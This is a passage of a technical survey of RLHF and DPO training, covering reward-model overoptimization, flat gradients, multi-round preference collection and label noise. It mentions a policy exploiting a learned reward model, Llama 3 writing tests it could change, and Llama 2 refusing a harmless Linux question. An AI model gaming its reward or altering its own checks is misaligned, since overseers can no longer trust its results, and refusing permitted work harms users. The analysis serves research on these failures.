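Some recent pipelines have no KL penalty, including the tool-use runs for Nemotron 3.5 Super. Without the penalty, the policy that exactly maximizes the objective always gives the highest-scoring answer (the last row of the table). Developers stop training before the policy reaches that point, so the learning rate and the number of steps determine how far it moves. A theorem stated for a particular β has little bearing on such a run. If a KL penalty only acts like early stopping, as it did in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments, a team may be able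 to drop it safely by choosing the stopping point carefully.

### Flat gradients

Policy-gradient training can also stall long before it reaches the target. If ten sampled answers all score between 0.70 and 0.71, none is far above the average, and the updates nearly cancel. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove that this can happen with a reward model that ranks every pair of answers correctly. Their theorem concerns the reward variance, meaning the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the current policy's answers to one prompt. The time that training needs to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to

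(average reward variance at the start)^(−1/3).

Cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 therefore makes this lower limit on training time ten times longer. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof, which assumes exact gradients and very small steps, also shows that low variance keeps the gradient from growing quickly later, so training can't soon escape the flat region.

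Multiplying every reward by ten raises the reward variance a hundredfold, but if the KL penalty is unchanged, it also changes the target policy in the same way as dividing β by ten. Razin and colleagues therefore put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them.

For their main experiment, they used a larger reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained five smaller ones on its labels, varying how many of the training pairs came from the policy itself. A sixth model kept the gold ranking but had smaller gaps between scores. They then trained Pythia-2.8B against each reward for six passes over the prompts.

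The sixth model ranked every pair correctly and had a variance of 0.11. Training on it raised the gold reward much more slowly than training on less accurate models, which had 59% to 66% accuracy on the policy's own answers and variances of 0.31 to 0.63. Even training on the gold reward itself, which had a variance of 0.26, did worse in the first couple of passes than training on one of the models that imitated it. With longer training, gains from the imitations levelled off sooner, and the gold reward could start to fall.

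After one pass, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. These figures come from a handful of reward models, one of them built to have high accuracy and low reward variance, so the negative correlation is not good evidence that accuracy is harmful. The average of accuracy and variance predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. More accurate reward models also tended to reach a given gold reward with less KL divergence.

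High reward variance alone does not guarantee a large rise in the gold reward. In a second experiment, which used public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate and the gold reward did not rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, because a reward model can give clearly different scores to one policy's likely answers but similar scores to another's. Best-of-n sampling is not affected by flat gradients, since it uses only the order of the scores.

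### Preferred answers that become less likely

DPO can miss its target in a different way. Its loss depends on the gap between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers, so training can reduce the loss while making both less likely. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*, and they produced it with a single prompt and one-token answers. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs. Other spellings of "yes" became more likely, which is harmless. But when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and the opposite answer, "Yes", was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

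The cause is how a language model computes its logits. A token's logit is the inner product of the token's vector with the model's hidden state, and a DPO step moves the hidden state along the difference between the preferred and the rejected token's vectors. Suppose the two coordinates stand for agreement and brevity, with "No" at [−1, 1], "Never" at [−1.5, 0] and "Yes" at [1, 1]. If "No" is preferred to "Never", the difference is [0.5, 1]. Adding it to the hidden state raises the logit of "No" by 0.5 and lowers that of "Never" by 0.75, as intended. But it also raises the logit of "Yes" by 1.5, because the subtraction cancels the disagreement that "No" and "Never" share.

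For longer answers, Razin and colleagues derive a similarity score from the hidden states of the two answers. They sum the hidden states over each answer's tokens, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. Pairs with high scores contribute most to the fall. In a safety experiment, DPO training meant to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe prompts instead lowered its refusal rate from 74.4% to 33.4%. Removing the high-scoring pairs prevented this drop, and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred answers.

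An answer can lose probability even when training works correctly. The exact reweighted policy also makes an answer less likely if its reward is below β · log Z, which is 0.86 in the three-answer example. An answer with reward 0.8 would therefore lose probability even though its reward is far above the reference policy's average. How harmful the drop is depends on which answers gain probability. Longer training doesn't always help, because in the example by Gopalan and colleagues even the exact minimizer of the DPO loss makes the best answer less likely.

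### Theory that counts computation

Most sample-size bounds count labels and ignore the work of optimization. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also counts the answers that the learner samples from the model. The learner in this paper chooses which answers to have scored, and its policies have the reweighted form, with a reward linear in fixed features.

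The optimal policy's largest probability ratio to the reference policy, C, is 72 in the three-answer example. Earlier work had shown that a learner that deliberately seeks informative answers can keep the number of labels small however large C is. Foster and colleagues prove that, unless a learner has a sizeable share of all possible answers scored, the number of samples it needs in the worst case still grows roughly in proportion to C. This growth continues up to a limit exponential in R/β, where R is the range of the rewards.

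The proof uses a task in which only one of many possible answers is good. The learner can keep sampling the reference policy until it produces that answer, or it can try different policies until one of them favours it. The time the second search takes grows exponentially with the number of features. Real tasks may be easier, because partly correct answers can earn some reward and lead the learner towards better ones.

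Their algorithm, SpannerSampling, comes close to the limit in two phases:

- The learner samples many pairs from the reference policy but asks for scores only when the two answers differ in a direction that its data do not yet cover. The number of scored pairs stays limited even if it samples millions.
- It then repeatedly fits a reward, draws an answer from the reweighted policy, has it scored and refits. Where the data are too thin to judge a difference in reward, it sets the estimated difference to zero, so that uncertain answers gain nothing.

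The algorithm draws from the reweighted policy by rejection sampling. It samples an answer from the reference policy and accepts it with probability proportional to exp(r/β), repeating until it accepts one. In the three-answer example, this takes 72 draws on average if the learner knows Z. With rewards between 0 and 10 and β = 1, it could take up to 22,000 draws for each answer the model gives a user, so the method moves much of the computation from training to use.

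Changing only the training loss can't make training efficient in general. Foster and colleagues prove that no method that explores only by sampling from policies in its class, as online versions of DPO do, is efficient in both labels and computing time on every problem. The proof assumes a standard conjecture that certain search problems take exponential time. The result doesn't cover rejection sampling, which samples from a distribution outside the class.

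They also show how exploring one token at a time could help. If the optimal policy makes each of 500 tokens at most twice as likely, C can be as large as 2^500, or about 3 × 10^150, while the ratio for each token is at most 2. The work their token-level method requires depends on the smaller ratio. The method assumes that changing only the reference policy's last layer can produce the optimal policy's next-token probabilities, and a linear reward does not guarantee this.

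These are worst-case results without experiments. The label bound for SpannerSampling grows with d², where d is the number of features. For 4,096 features, d² is about 17 million, before any other factor in the bound. The results still change how to read an ordinary theorem, since poor coverage also means that the policy it describes takes a lot of computation to find.

### Why two-stage training can win without new information

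If optimization were exact, a separate reward model would often be unnecessary. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that two-stage training and direct maximum likelihood give the same policy when the reward model and the policy can express the same rewards. This holds for any number of comparisons and any coverage. With a reference policy, the proof also requires the policy class to contain the optimal policies. Sampling from the policy can't add information about people's preferences either, because the reward model that scores the samples learned from the same comparisons.

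In practice the two methods give different results. Swamy and colleagues ran DPO on human comparisons for a summarization task with Pythia models and compared it with an online version. For the online version, they trained a reward model on the same comparisons from the same starting checkpoint, sampled 25 summaries per prompt, and used the highest- and lowest-scoring ones as a new pair. Both versions used the same optimizer and settings. The online version's win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, was 10 to 12 points higher across a range of dataset sizes.

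Swamy and colleagues argue that the gap arises because checking a summary may take a simpler function than writing one. Neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples, so RLHF's first stage finds a simple reward, and the second only has to search among policies that are optimal for simple rewards. DPO needs more data because it searches among all policies.

They tested this by removing the difference in complexity between writing a summary and checking one. With two-word summaries, writing is hardly more complicated than checking, and online training added about one point at most. They also replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference summary. A model that could compute this reward would have to know the reference summary, so it could copy it. With this reward, online training gave no improvement, although another pass of ordinary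 DPO still gave a small one.

Both results fit the explanation, but each test also changed something else. Two-word summaries leave less room for small errors in token probabilities to accumulate, so an explanation based on coverage also predicts a smaller gap. ROUGE-L may be hard for a reward model to learn from the available pairs, and a poor reward model can't improve a policy. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment by Razin, Lin and colleagues counts against a simple version of the explanation, because a DPO-style model learned to recognize correct routes almost perfectly but couldn't produce one.

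Swamy and colleagues give evidence against several rival explanations for the gap between online and offline training. Adding prompts nearly tripled the online data but barely raised the win rate, which makes it less likely that extra samples help by easing the optimization. Online training also improved a DPO policy when all the comparisons came from one model, so more varied data can't fully explain the gap. On coverage, they note that adding a KL penalty to DPO, as HyPO does, closes only part of the gap.

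Three further experiments would separate the explanations better:

- A gold reward model can label as many pairs as the team wants. Swamy and colleagues predict that the gap disappears with unlimited data. If DPO lags because its comparisons leave out answers that the policy might give, more pairs from the same distribution would not close it.
- The team can keep the prompts and answer lengths fixed and vary only how complicated the gold reward is. The gap should then shrink as the reward becomes more complicated, provided the reward model still learns it well. Coverage alone predicts no such trend.
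- Both final policies can be scored with the DPO loss on the training comparisons. If the online policy has the lower loss, ordinary DPO failed to minimize its own objective, and optimization is part of the cause. If ordinary DPO has the lower loss there but the higher loss on new comparisons, the cause is how it generalizes.

Swamy and colleagues found that online training improved an objective combining the likelihood of the data with a KL penalty. But ordinary DPO doesn't compute that penalty on samples from the policy it trains, so the improvement could come from either the likelihood or the penalty.

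### Checks on a trained policy

Among all policies with a given KL divergence from the reference policy, a reweighted version of the reference policy has the highest average reward. A team can't compute that maximum for a language model, but best-of-n sampling usually comes close to it. If the scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution, the best of 64 answers scores about 2.34 standard deviations above the average. Best-of-64 sampling has a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, and the maximum for that divergence is 2.52 standard deviations above the average.

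The team can therefore choose a checkpoint with a KL divergence of about 3.2 nats, sample 64 reference answers to each of several hundred prompts, and compare the average scores, using the same prompts and reward model for both sets of answers. If the checkpoint gains only 1.5 standard deviations, much of its divergence comes from changes that do not raise the score. The comparison works only early in training, since matching 10 nats takes about 60,000 samples per prompt.

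A low score doesn't prove that the checkpoint is worse, so it helps to have people compare its answers directly with the best-of-64 answers. If they like the checkpoint's answers at least as much, raising the score further was probably not worthwhile. If they prefer the best-of-64 answers, a better optimizer or a reward model whose scores vary more between answers may help. To check for flat gradients, the team can sample ten answers per prompt and count the prompts on which the scores hardly differ.

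Another check is to compute β · log(π/π₀) − r for several answers to the same prompt. Under the exact policy, every answer has the same value, which is −0.86 in the three-answer example. For the gradient learner that stopped early, the values are −0.23, −0.28 and −2.21. The third is much lower because training has not yet raised that answer's probability to its target. The check should include high-scoring answers from other models, because a policy that has missed an answer will rarely produce it when sampled.

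For DPO, the team can record the log-probability of the preferred answers during training. If it falls, they can read a few dozen new samples on the affected prompts to see whether the probability has moved to better answers or to answers that mean the opposite of the preferred ones.

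## Checking what changes when data come in several rounds

Zhu and colleagues' theorem describes a single round of data collection. Developers choose all the prompts and answers before annotators label any of them, so no label affects which pairs the annotators compare. Training starts after the labeling is finished.

Developers of large models often collect comparisons repeatedly, because training moves the policy towards answers that the existing data cover poorly. *RLHF Workflow* (2024), a guide to such training with open models, gives this poor coverage as a reason new data help. The second round's answers come from a policy trained on the first round's labels, so the procedure itself violates the single-round assumption.

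### Repeated collection in practice

Anthropic was an early user of the method. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues gave their annotators updated policies about once a week for roughly five weeks. For each update, they trained a new reward model on both old and new comparisons, then trained a new policy against it. Their helpfulness data contained 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, 52,000 from best-of-n sampling and 22,000 from the weekly policies.

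The final reward model, trained on all three kinds of data, predicted 74% of the held-out labels for the initial model's data, 70% for the best-of-n data and 67% for the weekly data. Bai and colleagues attribute the decline to better answers being harder to tell apart. They also trained two policies on datasets of equal size. The first used 44,000 comparisons from the initial model, and the second used about 15,000 of each kind. Annotators clearly preferred the second policy, so its advantage did not come from having more labels. But the best-of-n data may explain part of it, since the experiment did not test the weekly data separately.

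Meta also collected comparisons weekly for *Llama 2* (2023), more than a million in total, and trained five successive RLHF versions. The developers warn, citing earlier work, that a reward model's accuracy can quickly degrade on answers from a new policy, so they gathered comparisons of the latest model's answers before training each new version. As the models improved, annotators more often rated the two answers as nearly equal.

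A reward model's overall accuracy falls when a later round contains a larger share of pairs that annotators found close. The final helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of choices that annotators called "significantly better", 67.5% of "better", 60.9% of "slightly better" and 54.7% of "negligibly better" or "unsure". If each category held a quarter of the pairs, overall accuracy would be 66.0%. With shares of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, it would be 61.7%, even though accuracy within each category is the same. A fall in accuracy between rounds therefore does not prove that the reward model has become worse.

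*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes six rounds of post-training. In each round, Meta trained the reward model on all the preference data collected so far but used only the latest batches for DPO, so that the answers being compared would resemble those of the policy being trained. Meta also made the prompts more complex as the model improved.

More recently, *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) covers 15 versions of a chat model between January 2024 and April 2025, seven before launch and eight after. Its developers tracked user engagement, human win rates and the performance of their reward models. Once a model is in use, each version can influence who keeps using it and what they ask. If developers take later prompts from those conversations, the prompts depend on earlier labels too.

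Prompts can depend on earlier labels even within one round. Bai and colleagues' annotators chose one of two answers and continued the conversation from it, so each label helped determine the next prompt. A conversation typically contained about four comparisons. Annotators of Llama 3's tool-use conversations worked the same way.

### What later rounds do to the proof

The single-round proof treats all the compared pairs as fixed and requires each label error to be zero on average. If later pairs depend on earlier labels, they carry information about those labels, so the earlier errors are no longer zero on average once all the pairs are fixed.

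Suppose an answer's true win rate is 50%, and ten people compare it with another answer in the first round. If it wins four or fewer of those comparisons, the policy stops producing it and nobody compares it again. Otherwise, it gets 90 more comparisons in the second round. The answer has a 38% chance of being dropped, in which case its observed win rate averages 34%. If it stays, its observed win rate averages 51%. The overall average is about 44%, below the true 50%, even though every label was fair.

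The bias is downward because further rounds correct overrated answers, which become more common and receive new labels, but not underrated ones, which disappear from the data. Repeated collection is therefore well suited to correcting the errors that cause overoptimization, but it can permanently lose good answers that happen to be underrated early on.

Theorists repair the proof by taking the labels in order. Given everything that happened before a comparison, including the choice of pair, its label error still averages zero under the Bradley–Terry model. A sum of such errors is a martingale, and it obeys bounds much like those for independent errors. For linear regression with fixed features, feature differences of length at most 1 and a penalty of λ on the squared weights, the standard bound for adaptively chosen data replaces d with roughly

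d · log(1 + n/(dλ)).

With 4,096 features, 100,000 comparisons and λ = 1, the logarithm is 3.2, so, ignoring constants, the bound grows by a factor of about 1.8. Logistic labels also introduce the curvature factor from the original theorem.

A simpler repair is to fit the last layer to the latest round alone. The single-round theorem then applies if the team chooses all of that round's pairs before anyone labels them and the theorem's other assumptions hold. With six equal rounds, this leaves a sixth of the data and makes the bound 2.4 times as large if coverage is the same. In this example, the martingale bound on all the data is the better choice.

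Neither repair works if developers keep or drop comparisons based on their labels. Bai and colleagues dropped comparisons with the weakest stated preference, and Meta kept only "better" and "significantly better" for Llama 3. Suppose 60% of people choose the first answer, half of them strongly, and 40% choose the second, a quarter of them strongly. If developers keep only the strong preferences, the first answer wins 75% of the time, and the estimated reward gap rises from 0.4 to 1.1. The errors in the remaining labels no longer average zero, regardless of how the team chose the pairs.

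### Regret bounds

When data are collected in several rounds, theorists often bound the regret, which is the policy's total shortfall against the best policy over all rounds. Dividing the regret by the number of rounds T gives the average shortfall. If regret grows like √T, running a hundred times as many rounds cuts the average to a tenth. If it grows like log T, the average falls almost in proportion to 1/T.

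Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, prove a bound of the second kind. In each round of their algorithm, one answer comes from the current policy and one from the reference policy. After each label, the learner refits its preference model to all the data by maximum likelihood and moves to the policy that is optimal for the new estimate. With high probability, the regret is at most a constant times

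e^(1/β) · D · log(N · T/δ),

where N is the number of candidate preference functions and δ is the allowed chance of failure. D is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a new comparison can still separate candidates that agreed on the earlier ones.

The result holds for general preferences, and a similar one holds for Bradley–Terry rewards between 0 and 1. Both require realizability and exact optimization. The factor e^(1/β) is about 22,000 for β = 0.1. If D is 10, the bound on the average shortfall drops below 1 only after more than 220,000 comparisons, even before counting the logarithm and the constant. Until then, the bound gives no useful assurance, because the rewards themselves differ by at most 1.

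Developers collect large batches of labels instead of updating the model after every label. *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024) analyses this case, and each batch's policies depend on all the earlier data. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) also allows for an initial fixed dataset, such as the 1.5 million open-source comparisons that Meta kept throughout Llama 2's training.

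These analyses allow the answers to adapt between rounds but assume that the same preference function produces every label. Wu and colleagues and the batch analysis also assume that every prompt comes from one fixed distribution. Llama 3's prompts became more complex over time, which violates that assumption. New labelling guidelines would also change the preference function.

### New labels and new scores

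In these bounds, n is the number of human labels. If an existing reward model scores a million new answers, the policy gets more training data but n stays the same. As Swamy and colleagues argue, these scores add no information about people's preferences.

In Llama 3's pipeline, annotators compared new answers in every round, while the reward model selected the best of typically 10 to 30 samples per prompt for supervised fine-tuning. Scoring the policy's current answers with the reward model can help optimization by identifying which ones score highest, but it does not count as a new round of preference data.

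Information from outside the reward model can come from sources other than people. Meta found that training its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on its own generated code did not help and could make it worse. Meta then ran the code through parsers and tests and had the model revise solutions that failed. About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first but then corrected. The model also wrote the tests and could change them, so passing them was only partly independent evidence that a solution was correct.

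### Four rounds with a gold reward model

Human labels make it hard to measure how several rounds affect overoptimization, because the labelers and their guidelines change along with the model. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) kept the standard for judging responses fixed by using a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. Their policy was a supervised fine-tuned Pythia model with 410 million parameters.

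In each of four rounds, the current policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the pairs. Wolf and colleagues then trained a reward model with 70 million parameters, or 160 million in some runs, and optimized the policy against it for 6,000 steps of PPO. Every 300 steps they scored answers to 2,000 unseen prompts. They repeated most configurations with eight random seeds.

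| Choice in each round | Options | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | Latest round; a sample of fixed size from all rounds; all comparisons | Keeping all was best, and the sample was slightly better than the latest round |
| Reward model | Latest; average score of all models; lowest score; averaged weights | Little difference between the latest and the averages at 70 million parameters; average and lowest scores improved greatly at 160 million |
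| Starting policy | Supervised model; last policy; a mixture of the last policy's initial and final weights | The supervised model was most robust |

When all comparisons were kept and the policy was restarted from the supervised model, the gap between the learned score and the gold score narrowed in each round. In the first round, the gold score became negative beyond a KL divergence of about 200 nats. By the fourth round, it stayed positive beyond that point under all three ways of combining the data. Keeping all comparisons helped most between 50 and 200 nats.

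Much of the benefit of keeping comparisons from every round comes from having more data, since the fourth reward model had 4,000 comparisons instead of 1,000. Fresh answers also helped, because policies trained with only the latest 1,000 comparisons did better in the fourth round than in the first, though that configuration had only four seeds. Wolf and colleagues did not train a reward model on 4,000 comparisons from the first policy, so they don't show whether four rounds are better than one round with the same total number of labels.

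When training continued from the last policy, the policy overoptimized again in the second round, and its average gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Starting from mixed weights gave steady improvement on average but could not correct the most overoptimized runs. Restarting from the supervised model discards these errors, but also anything useful the policy had learned.

Gains shrank after three rounds for most methods, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth under every design. Wolf and colleagues also compared the full distributions of learned and gold scores, because a policy can exploit high scores that hardly affect the mean. In every round, the two distributions moved apart again at high KL divergence.

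Repeatedly retraining a reward model may not converge. Wolf and colleagues apply the theory of performative prediction, in which a reward model is stable if retraining it on the answers of a policy optimized against it leaves it unchanged. The theory guarantees convergence to a stable model if, among other conditions, a small change in the reward model changes the policy's answers only slightly. That condition is implausible at the experiment's KL weight of 0.0001, because under exact optimization, raising an answer's reward by 0.001 would multiply its odds by about 22,000.

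The penalty is so weak that moving 200 nats subtracts only 0.02 reward units, which also makes overoptimization easier than in many pipelines. The first round may have been unusually poor because it had only 1,000 comparisons, about half of what Gao and colleagues' reward models needed to do much better than chance. Part of the second round's improvement could therefore come from reaching a workable amount of data. Given these limits, larger models may need a different number of rounds, and a gold model can't show what happens when people's standards change.

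### What several rounds can make worse

Bai and colleagues did not keep the same annotators throughout, and they expect annotator quality improved during the project. They note that this may complicate judging the weekly updates. Meta gave Llama 3's annotators systematic feedback, which can improve labels, but early and late labels may then follow different standards.

Pooling labels collected under different guidelines averages their standards. Suppose longer answers won 65% of 60,000 early comparisons, but win only 45% of 20,000 similar comparisons under new guidelines. Together they win 60%, so a reward model trained on all the labels still favours longer answers, although annotators following the current guidelines more often prefer shorter ones. Martingale bounds don't help, because they account for how the team chose the pairs but assume that the reward stays fixed.

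Answers can also become more alike. Bai and colleagues note that RLHF tends to reduce the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its answers are. They partly countered this by showing annotators answers from several versions of the model at once. Meta found that, after RLHF, the best temperature for sampling 10 to 100 answers from Llama 2 and choosing among them was 1.2 to 1.3. A temperature above 1 makes sampling more random than the model's own probabilities, so this finding is consistent with narrower output, though Meta did not report it as a measure of entropy.

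Labels are less informative when the two answers are similar. If the typical difference between two answers shrinks to a fifth of its size and the reward gap falls from 1 to 0.2, the better answer wins 55% of the time instead of 73%. The team then needs about 20 times as many labels to estimate the same reward weights equally well.

A policy can also lose abilities between rounds. The third RLHF version of Llama 2 was worse than earlier ones at writing rhyming poems. Until then, Meta had fine-tuned each version only on the best samples from the version before it. Meta then added top samples from all earlier versions and reports considerable improvement, but gives no figures.

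Errors can persist when the judge is related to the policy. Meta started Llama 2's reward models from chat model checkpoints so that both would have the same knowledge, arguing that a mismatch could lead the reward model to favour hallucinations. But the two models can then share mistakes as well, and the reward model may accept a false claim that the policy inherited from an earlier checkpoint. For Llama 3, Meta used earlier versions of the model to judge code for fine-tuning, which carries the same risk.

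The choice of reference policy determines whether a judge's error accumulates across rounds. Suppose a judge overrates a stock phrase by 0.2 reward units in every round, β is 0.1, and 1% of the original policy's answers contain the phrase. Exact optimization multiplies the odds of the phrase by e², or about 7.4, so it appears in 7% of answers after one round. If each new policy becomes the next reference policy, the phrase appears in 36% of answers after two rounds and 80% after three. If every round uses the original reference policy, the share stays at 7%. In general, k rounds with the same reward and a reference updated each round are equivalent to one round with β divided by k, so a theorem for the stated β does not describe the final policy.

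### Running a new round

Before collecting labels, the team should save the policies that will write the answers and record the sampling settings and the version of the guidelines. It should also reserve some prompts for testing and keep them out of training in all later rounds. With a budget of 10,000 comparisons, a reasonable division would be:

| Comparisons | Pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | Answers from the latest policies to new prompts, with 1,000 pairs held out | Train and test the reward model on current answers |
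| 1,500 | The latest policy against the previous one | Measure whether the last round helped |
| 1,000 | Answers from earlier policies, including ones that later policies rarely give | Correct underrated answers and detect lost abilities |
| 500 | Pairs from earlier rounds, labelled again by current annotators | Detect changes in guidelines or judgment |

For Llama 2, Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch. During annotation, it sampled from both the new and the previous model, so it could compare the two without collecting extra labels. With 1,500 labels, the win rate between two policies has a margin of error of about 2.5 percentage points.

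To interpret the relabelled pairs, the team needs to know how often different annotators agreed in the earlier round. Suppose they agreed on 73% of 500 pairs, but current annotators agree with the old labels on only 65% of another 500 similar pairs. This 8-point difference exceeds the margin of error of about 6 points, so the team should check which kinds of answer, such as long answers or refusals, annotators now prefer more or less often, and relabel or drop the affected comparisons. If the relabelled pairs show no important change, the team can keep all the old data for the reward model, an approach that Wolf and colleagues' results support.

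Before retraining the reward model, the team should test the old one on the new held-out labels. Its predicted win rates are more informative here than its accuracy. After retraining, the team can compare a reward model trained on all rounds with one trained only on the latest, using held-out pairs from every round. Restarting the policy from the supervised model is a safer default than continuing from the last policy, especially if that policy was overoptimized.

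Repeated use also makes a test set less reliable. Suppose a team tests 20 equally good checkpoints, each with 1,000 separate labels and a true win rate of 55%. The highest measured win rate will average about 58%, purely by luck. The team should choose checkpoints on one held-out set, measure the chosen one on another, and replace the second set once its results have influenced a later round.

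## Deciding which failures cost the most

A typical pipeline violates several of the seven assumptions at once, so a team has to choose which failure to deal with first. Four questions about the resulting error help:

- Does it shrink as the team collects more data of the same kind?
- Does it grow as training moves the policy further from the reference policy?
- Would the reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons reveal it?
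- Is there a cheap remedy?

The most harmful errors persist with more data, grow as training continues, leave held-out accuracy unchanged and are hard to fix. These properties describe the kind of error, but the team still has to measure its size.

A reward model's held-out accuracy can mislead because each stage of RLHF has a different target. The reward model learns to predict comparisons, the policy learns to raise its score from the reward model, and developers then judge the policy on benchmarks or by asking people. Lambert and Calandra (2023), in *The Alignment Ceiling*, call this objective mismatch and criticize the common practice of treating a rising reward as proof of a better model. In one of their examples, Llama 2 refused to explain how to kill a Linux process because it confused stopping a program with killing a living being. DPO trains the reward and the policy together, which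 reduces the mismatch between them, but its comparisons can still differ from what developers test. *The Alignment Ceiling* is a position paper and does not measure how much harm the mismatch does.

### More labels or less bias

Suppose the learned reward has a sampling error of 0.5 with 10,000 comparisons, plus a fixed error of 0.2 because the reward model can't represent the true reward. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so it reaches 0.2 when n is 10,000 · (0.5/0.2)², or 62,500.

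| Comparisons | Sampling error | Fixed error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 62,500 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 250,000 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

Beyond 62,500 comparisons, removing the fixed error would help more than collecting unlimited new labels. At 62,500, halving the sampling error takes another 187,500 comparisons, which would cost $93,750 at $0.50 each. Halving the fixed error would help just as much, so it is better to spend on a better model class or clearer labelling guidelines if they can do this for less than $93,750.

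A team can estimate the sampling error and the fixed error in an experiment with a gold reward model. Suppose the total error is 0.70 with 10,000 comparisons and 0.45 with 40,000. If the sampling error shrinks as 1/√n, it has halved from 0.50 to 0.25, and the fixed error is 0.20. A third run with 160,000 comparisons should then give a total error of about 0.33. If it doesn't, the 1/√n rule does not fit.

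In this calculation, n is the number of independent labels. In the earlier example of 20 annotators whose errors had a correlation of 0.02, the effective number of labels never exceeded 1,000. The sampling error would then stay above 1.5 no matter how many labels those 20 people produced. The remedy would be to hire more annotators.

### Experiments that change one factor at a time

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) made the broadest comparison of this kind in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2, and changed one part of preference training at a time. They averaged results over 11 benchmarks in six categories. The starting model's average was 56.8.

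| Factor | Change | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Preference data | Worst of 14 datasets to best, with DPO | 51.5 to 61.0 |
| Algorithm | DPO to PPO, on the best dataset | 61.0 to 62.2 |
| Reward model size | 13 billion to 70 billion parameters | 62.2 to 62.8 |
| Reward model data | UltraFeedback to a larger mixture, at 13 billion | 62.2 to 61.6 |
| Training prompts | Adding mathematics and code prompts, at 70 billion | 62.8 to 62.4 |

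Ivison and colleagues conclude that preference data matter most, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. But the comparison favored the data, since the best and worst of 14 options will usually differ more than two options do. The datasets also ranged from about 7,000 to 500,000 comparisons and differed in their prompts, answers and labels, so the 9.5-point range doesn't show whether the labels or the coverage caused it. A comparison within UltraFeedback comes closer to isolating the labels. This dataset includes an overall score for each answer and separate scores for qualities such as helpfulness, and replacing the overall score with the average of the separate ones raised the result from 60.3 to 61.0.

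*Does RLHF Scale?* (Hou, Du et al., 2024) varied model size and the amount of data, mostly on reasoning tasks. PPO with four sampled answers per prompt raised a 9-billion-parameter model's average score from 50.7 to 52.3 with a 9-billion-parameter reward model, and to 53.5 with a 32-billion-parameter one. Replacing PPO with GRPO made almost no difference. During training on more than 200,000 prompts, the reward rose steadily while benchmark scores soon levelled off, as objective mismatch would predict.

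With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the gain from RLHF fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. Hou and colleagues suspect that inaccurate rewards caused the drop, but a larger policy also starts with a higher score and has less room to improve. Training the reward model on more varied prompts helped more than training it on additional answers to the same prompts.

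In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), using a 72-billion-parameter reward model instead of a 7-billion-parameter one raised accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition by about 3%, but code results differed by less than 1%. The smaller reward model also tended to make answers longer. More prompts do not always help policy training. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that performance fell when the share of newly collected prompts rose from 10% to 20% or 50%.

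### What flipped labels do

Researchers can measure how much wrong labels harm training by deliberately reversing some labels. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, trained a 770-million-parameter model with DPO on labels from a gold reward model. They introduced errors by reversing labels at random, making choices less predictable when the two answers were close in quality, or adding noise to the gold scores.

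When the label error rate was below 30%, raising it by ten points lowered the policy's win rate against its starting model by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Even with 45% of labels wrong, the policy won more than half the time. At equal rates, the three kinds of error did similar harm, and a stronger KL penalty did not help. Training only on pairs with a clear difference in quality helped against the two kinds of error that mostly affect close pairs, but it discarded over half the data and relied on the gold model's scores, which a real team doesn't have.

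In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, on Anthropic's preference data. Reversing 10% of the labels at random lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers halved when about 16% of the labels were wrong in the smaller model's training data, and about 33% in the larger model's. Wu describes this as losing half the reward signal, which overstates the damage. If 16% of labels are reversed at random, a 95% win rate becomes 81% and the fitted score gap falls from 3 to 1.4, but the answers stay in the same order and a smaller β can compensate for the smaller gap.

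Consistent errors did more damage. When Wu reversed every pair among the 30% with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared in both models, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. In Gao, Alon and Metzler's experiment, the better answer in a close pair still had at least an even chance of being preferred, so collecting more labels would eventually show the right order. More labels would have repeated the error in Wu's experiment, because the worse answer in each reversed pair was always marked as preferred.

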